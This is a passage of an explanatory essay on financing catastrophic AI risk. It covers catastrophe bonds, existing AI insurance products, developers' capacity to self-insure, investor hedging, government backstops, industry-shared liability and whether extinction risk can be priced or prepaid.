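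By Reti and Weil's figures, the developers would pay $50 million a year for an average annual payout of $7 million to $10 million. This estimate depends more on the assumed 2% expected loss than on the method of calculation, and there is no loss record to check that assumption against. At the margins they use, investors would earn more than the money market unless the true expected loss were five to seven times as high. Most of the premium would compensate investors for uncertainty about the expected loss.

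The essay also does not specify whether the 2% is the risk for each developer or for all five together. If each developer has its own bond, a disaster caused by one of them releases only about $70 million to $100 million. A shared bond could pay out in full for any one disaster, but its size depends on the combined risk. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of causing a total loss, the chance that at least one did would be 9.6%, and at five to seven times the expected loss, $50 million would buy only about $75 million to $105 million of cover. The full $350 million to $500 million is available for a single disaster only if 2% is the combined risk, or about 0.4% per developer.

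Reti and Weil expect legal requirements and growing confidence to expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same margins, a market of that size would cost the five developers a total of $300 million to $700 million a year, or $60 million to $140 million each.

### What insurers already cover

Companies can already buy some AI insurance, in smaller amounts. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements up to May 2026. Insurers had a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 possible pairs. About 53% of those were offers of cover, 20% were exclusions, and 27% were "silent" cases, where an older policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it, so a claim would depend on disputed wording. These figures come from marketing material rather than contracts, and the real share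 of firm cover is probably much smaller, according to the paper.

The products tend to specialise. Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for models that become less accurate over time, while Armilla covers false answers and Coalition pays for help in responding to deepfakes. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit. But since the same month, US insurers that use the industry's standard forms have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which applies to 39 of the 55 threats by the paper's count.

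None of the 26 products covers the combined losses when a fault in one widely used model hits many insurers' clients at once. The paper argues that this kind of failure, unlike a hurricane, has no natural trigger or scale of severity. Clients would also be unwilling to pay a premium that allowed for the worst case. The paper lists six possible remedies in their expected order of appearance, with catastrophe bonds fifth, just before a government backstop.

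Insurers may be carrying more of this risk than they intended because, according to Rosanes, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies. Trout and colleagues think AI cover could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers share data and standards, but they advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. A bond would therefore have to cover those failures.

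Developers have also had trouble insuring themselves. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. EconoFact notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for such costs.

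Anthropic warned prospective shareholders on 26 October 2026, in the public filing for its stock market listing, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

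### Could the developers pay for themselves?

Critics of the pandemic bond argued that the World Bank could have borne the loss itself. That argument applies at least as strongly to the largest AI developers, for disasters of the size that Reti and Weil's bonds would cover. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than OpenAI's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). It took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, or about $90 million a day. The suggested $10 million premium is less than three hours of that revenue, and the $100 million of cover it might buy is little more than one day of it.

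A developer could instead put $100 million of its own capital in a trust. If it could earn 15% by investing that money in its business, rather than 3.81% on Treasury bills, the trust would cost it about $11 million a year, slightly more than the bond would. But a company of this size doesn't need to set money aside to pay a $100 million claim.

Anthropic might not be able to pay a $100 billion claim, because its valuation is not cash and it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. If its model had just caused a disaster, the company would have to raise money when few investors wanted its shares. Money already in a trust account would be very valuable then, but bonds could not supply it on that scale. At margins of 10% to 14%, $100 billion of cover would cost $10 billion to $14 billion a year, or 31% to 43% of Anthropic's annualized first-half revenue.

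The largest developers could therefore afford bonds mainly for losses they could pay themselves. Smaller developers would have more use for the money but less reason to buy cover, since bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. Some demand might come from customers, because Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities in its IPO filing (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), and a customer relying on one might want funds set aside to pay it. Without such demand, a sizable market would probably develop only if the law required developers to buy cover.

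### Who would buy the bonds

Reti and Weil see hedge funds, specialist catastrophe bond funds and other institutions as the natural investors. The early cyber bonds attracted about 10 to 15 investors. If a similar number bought $350 million to $500 million of AI bonds, each would need to invest roughly $25 million to $50 million.

Parts of the industry are interested. A joint analysis by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics found that AI and supply chains are creating new routes for losses to spread (Willard, 2026, *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*). Swiss Re sponsors insurance-linked securities (ILS), the group of investments that includes catastrophe bonds, and manages funds that buy them, so it would benefit from a larger market. Luca Albertini of the fund manager Leadenhall Capital Partners stressed the need for suitable fund structures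 (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*). Investors who chose a fund for its hurricane risk may not want AI risk in it.

### Losing money when shares fall

Unlike a hurricane, an AI disaster would probably coincide with a fall in share prices. Since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, the leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, according to Trout and colleagues. A pension fund that owns the index already has a large stake in AI.

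The effect on the margin depends on how much more investors value an extra dollar when they have less money. Suppose a fund is considering a small purchase of a bond with a 2% yearly chance of total loss, and the fund values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to its wealth. A dollar is then worth twice as much to the fund after it has lost half its money.

If the bond covers hurricanes, a disaster leaves the fund's other holdings unchanged. The fund breaks even when the margin it earns in 98% of years makes up for the principal it loses in the other 2%:

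2% / 98% = 2.04%

If the bond covers AI disasters and the same disaster cuts the value of the fund's other holdings by 40%, each dollar lost on the bond is worth 1 / 0.6, or 1.67 ordinary dollars. The lowest acceptable margin is then:

2.04% × 1.67 = 3.4%

On $500 million of cover, the difference would cost the developers $6.8 million a year. A more cautious fund would charge much more. If the value it placed on a dollar rose with the cube of that ratio, it would need a margin of 9.4%. None of these figures includes a charge for the chance that the 2% estimate is wrong.

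A 40% fall across a whole fund is extreme, and the effect would be weaker for smaller disasters. Past cyber incidents had little lasting effect on share prices. An attack that cut power to one region for a day might trigger a bond without moving the stock market much. Correlation would raise the price most for bonds that covered only the worst disasters.

### Betting against technology shares

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. Suppose an investor owns $10 million of an AI bond and earns a margin of 10%, or $1 million a year. The simplest bet is to borrow $25 million of AI shares, sell them and buy them back later. If an AI disaster cuts their price by 40%, the investor gains $10 million, enough to replace the lost principal. But if the shares rise by 20% in an ordinary year, the investor loses $5 million, or five years of margin.

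Put options, which gain value when shares fall, limit the investor's cost to the price of the option. They would still be expensive, because AI shares could fall by 40% without any disaster. Trout and colleagues describe growing concern that the investment boom is a bubble. If a 40% fall had a 5% chance each year, options that paid $10 million would cost about $500,000 a year even at a fair price, which is half the margin. The investor would be paying for protection against any such crash to cover a much less likely disaster. The seller would also lose money in an AI disaster and would charge for that.

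The hedge makes more sense for an investor who already wants to bet against AI shares. A hedge fund expecting a crash could use the bond's margin to help pay for its options while it waited. Such funds might provide some of the money for a small market, though they would stop buying if they no longer expected a crash. Pension funds that already own AI shares could more easily reduce their risk by selling some of those shares.

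### How much of a disaster would it pay for?

The next table compares several amounts of cover with three sizes of loss. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites the largest loss, an estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

| Loss | One developer's $100 million bond | $500 million for all five | $5 billion, if the market grows | The whole $66 billion catastrophe bond market |
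|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 66% |
| $16 trillion | 0.0006% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The first AI bonds could cover a meaningful share of the losses from a $1 billion disaster. After a $100 billion disaster, they would pay at most half a cent for each dollar of loss, even though such a disaster would be smaller than Hurricane Katrina, whose total damage Friedman puts at $125 billion. The last column is only a measure of scale, because investors have already committed that money to other risks.

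A quick payout can be worth more than the share of the loss it covers if it pays for repairs that prevent further damage. But the wider economic harm could be many times the direct loss. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown. They compare it with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which destroyed about $42 billion of property in 2026 dollars but cost the economy some $150 billion in all. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks, so airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans.

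A catastrophe bond would stay in force until it matured, whereas an insurer can refuse to renew a one-year policy after a disaster elsewhere in the industry. However, $500 million of bonds would protect very little economic activity.

### Where a government would come in

A government backstop becomes necessary at losses of $100 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover developers directly. Any developer training a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to join the program and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Trout argues that governments already bear much of this risk, since they could not credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry. The fees would charge developers in advance for a guarantee they now get free.

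A government can provide very large cover more cheaply than investors can. Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A government could charge the developer a fee equal to the expected loss, which is $100 million. If investors charged five times the expected loss for a one-year bond, the developer would pay $500 million, and the investors would have to put up $100 billion of collateral. The government could instead borrow the money after the disaster, although taxpayers would bear any loss that the fees didn't cover.

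To estimate the 0.1%, Trout would have the government regularly survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the method pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If most people answer honestly, each respondent also earns the most by answering honestly. A developer would still want its own fee to be low, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting it.

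This method could improve on the US nuclear programme, which based fees on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators little reason to run the plant more safely. But the survey pays experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if most of them share a mistaken belief about AI. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Government cover can also make companies less careful if it is too cheap. Trout and colleagues note that the US government's terrorism programme is a straight subsidy, with some evidence of moral hazard, whereas its nuclear programme has earned a modest net revenue.

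Friedman proposes that the rest of the AI industry pay before taxpayers do. If a developer caused a disaster and could not pay all the damages, the other developers would share the remainder according to how risky each was. A formula might estimate that risk from their computing power, the size of their models and their AI revenue. Each developer would have a reason to watch its competitors. In the simplest version, the others would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, so that company would still have an incentive to be careful.

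Correlation weakens this plan too. If a developer could pay only $30 billion of a $100 billion loss, its competitors would owe the other $70 billion while their share prices were falling. Some of them might go bankrupt as well. The government would probably still have to cover part of the loss, but less than if the industry had promised nothing.

### Why the price leaves out extinction

Anthropic's filing also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. No bond can compensate for extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payout. A bond's price also cannot measure the risk of extinction.

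Suppose an investor who cares only about average returns is choosing between an AI bond and a Treasury bill for one year. Let q be the chance of extinction, p the chance of a covered disaster if humanity survives, r the return on the bill and m the bond's risk margin. The bond pays nothing after a covered disaster, and neither investment is worth anything after extinction. Their average values per dollar invested are:

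bond = (1 − q)(1 − p)(1 + r + m)

Treasury bill = (1 − q)(1 + r)

The investor will accept any margin that makes the bond worth at least as much as the bill. The chance of extinction, q, doesn't affect the lowest acceptable margin, because both values are multiplied by (1 − q). With p at 2% and r at 3.81%, that margin is 2.1% whether q is zero or 10%.

A higher risk of extinction could raise the margin indirectly if it also made smaller disasters more likely. But an investor who believed that AI would either work well or kill everyone would set p at zero and demand no margin. A regulator who took that low price as evidence of safety would be badly wrong. AI share prices don't reflect extinction risk either. They rose the day after Anthropic's filing, according to EconoTimes, probably because investors were more interested in its revenue.

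Trout points out that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, since they could not pay claims after an existential catastrophe. A fee charged before each training run could still discourage a dangerous run, because the developer would have to pay it before any catastrophe.

### Paying people in advance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk from AI, applies similar reasoning in his idea of "apocalypse insurance". He argues that developers should pay premiums in advance to the people whose lives they put at risk if nobody could collect after a disaster. He considers it an indirect form of theft to expose others to a loss that one could never repay.

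One critic estimated the premium at about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 for each person alive. The critic used a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100, an estimate from forecasters with strong records, and valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, excluding the value of human life. The expected loss was then spread over 77 years. If five developers shared the premium equally, each would owe $20 billion a year, about 60% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-half rate.

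The result depends almost entirely on the probability. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of AI experts whose median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%. At that probability, the same formula would give a premium of $1.3 trillion a year. No market could settle which figure was right, so a government would have to choose one, perhaps with a survey like Trout's. The payments would also need to fall when a developer reduced the risk, or they would give it no incentive to do so.

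Critics raised two further difficulties. A developer might offer to pay with a share of the future instead of cash, such as by promising to keep 9% of the wealth that a superintelligent AI created rather than 10%. On paper, the extra 1% could be worth far more than the premium, but the developer would have paid nothing and the danger would be the same. And if the law accepted only cash, the premium might stop a project that had a 99% chance of making life much better for everyone. Soares agrees that the scheme is underspecified. He says his point was that society should not let developers take this risk without compensating the people who bear it, and that he was not proposing a particular policy.
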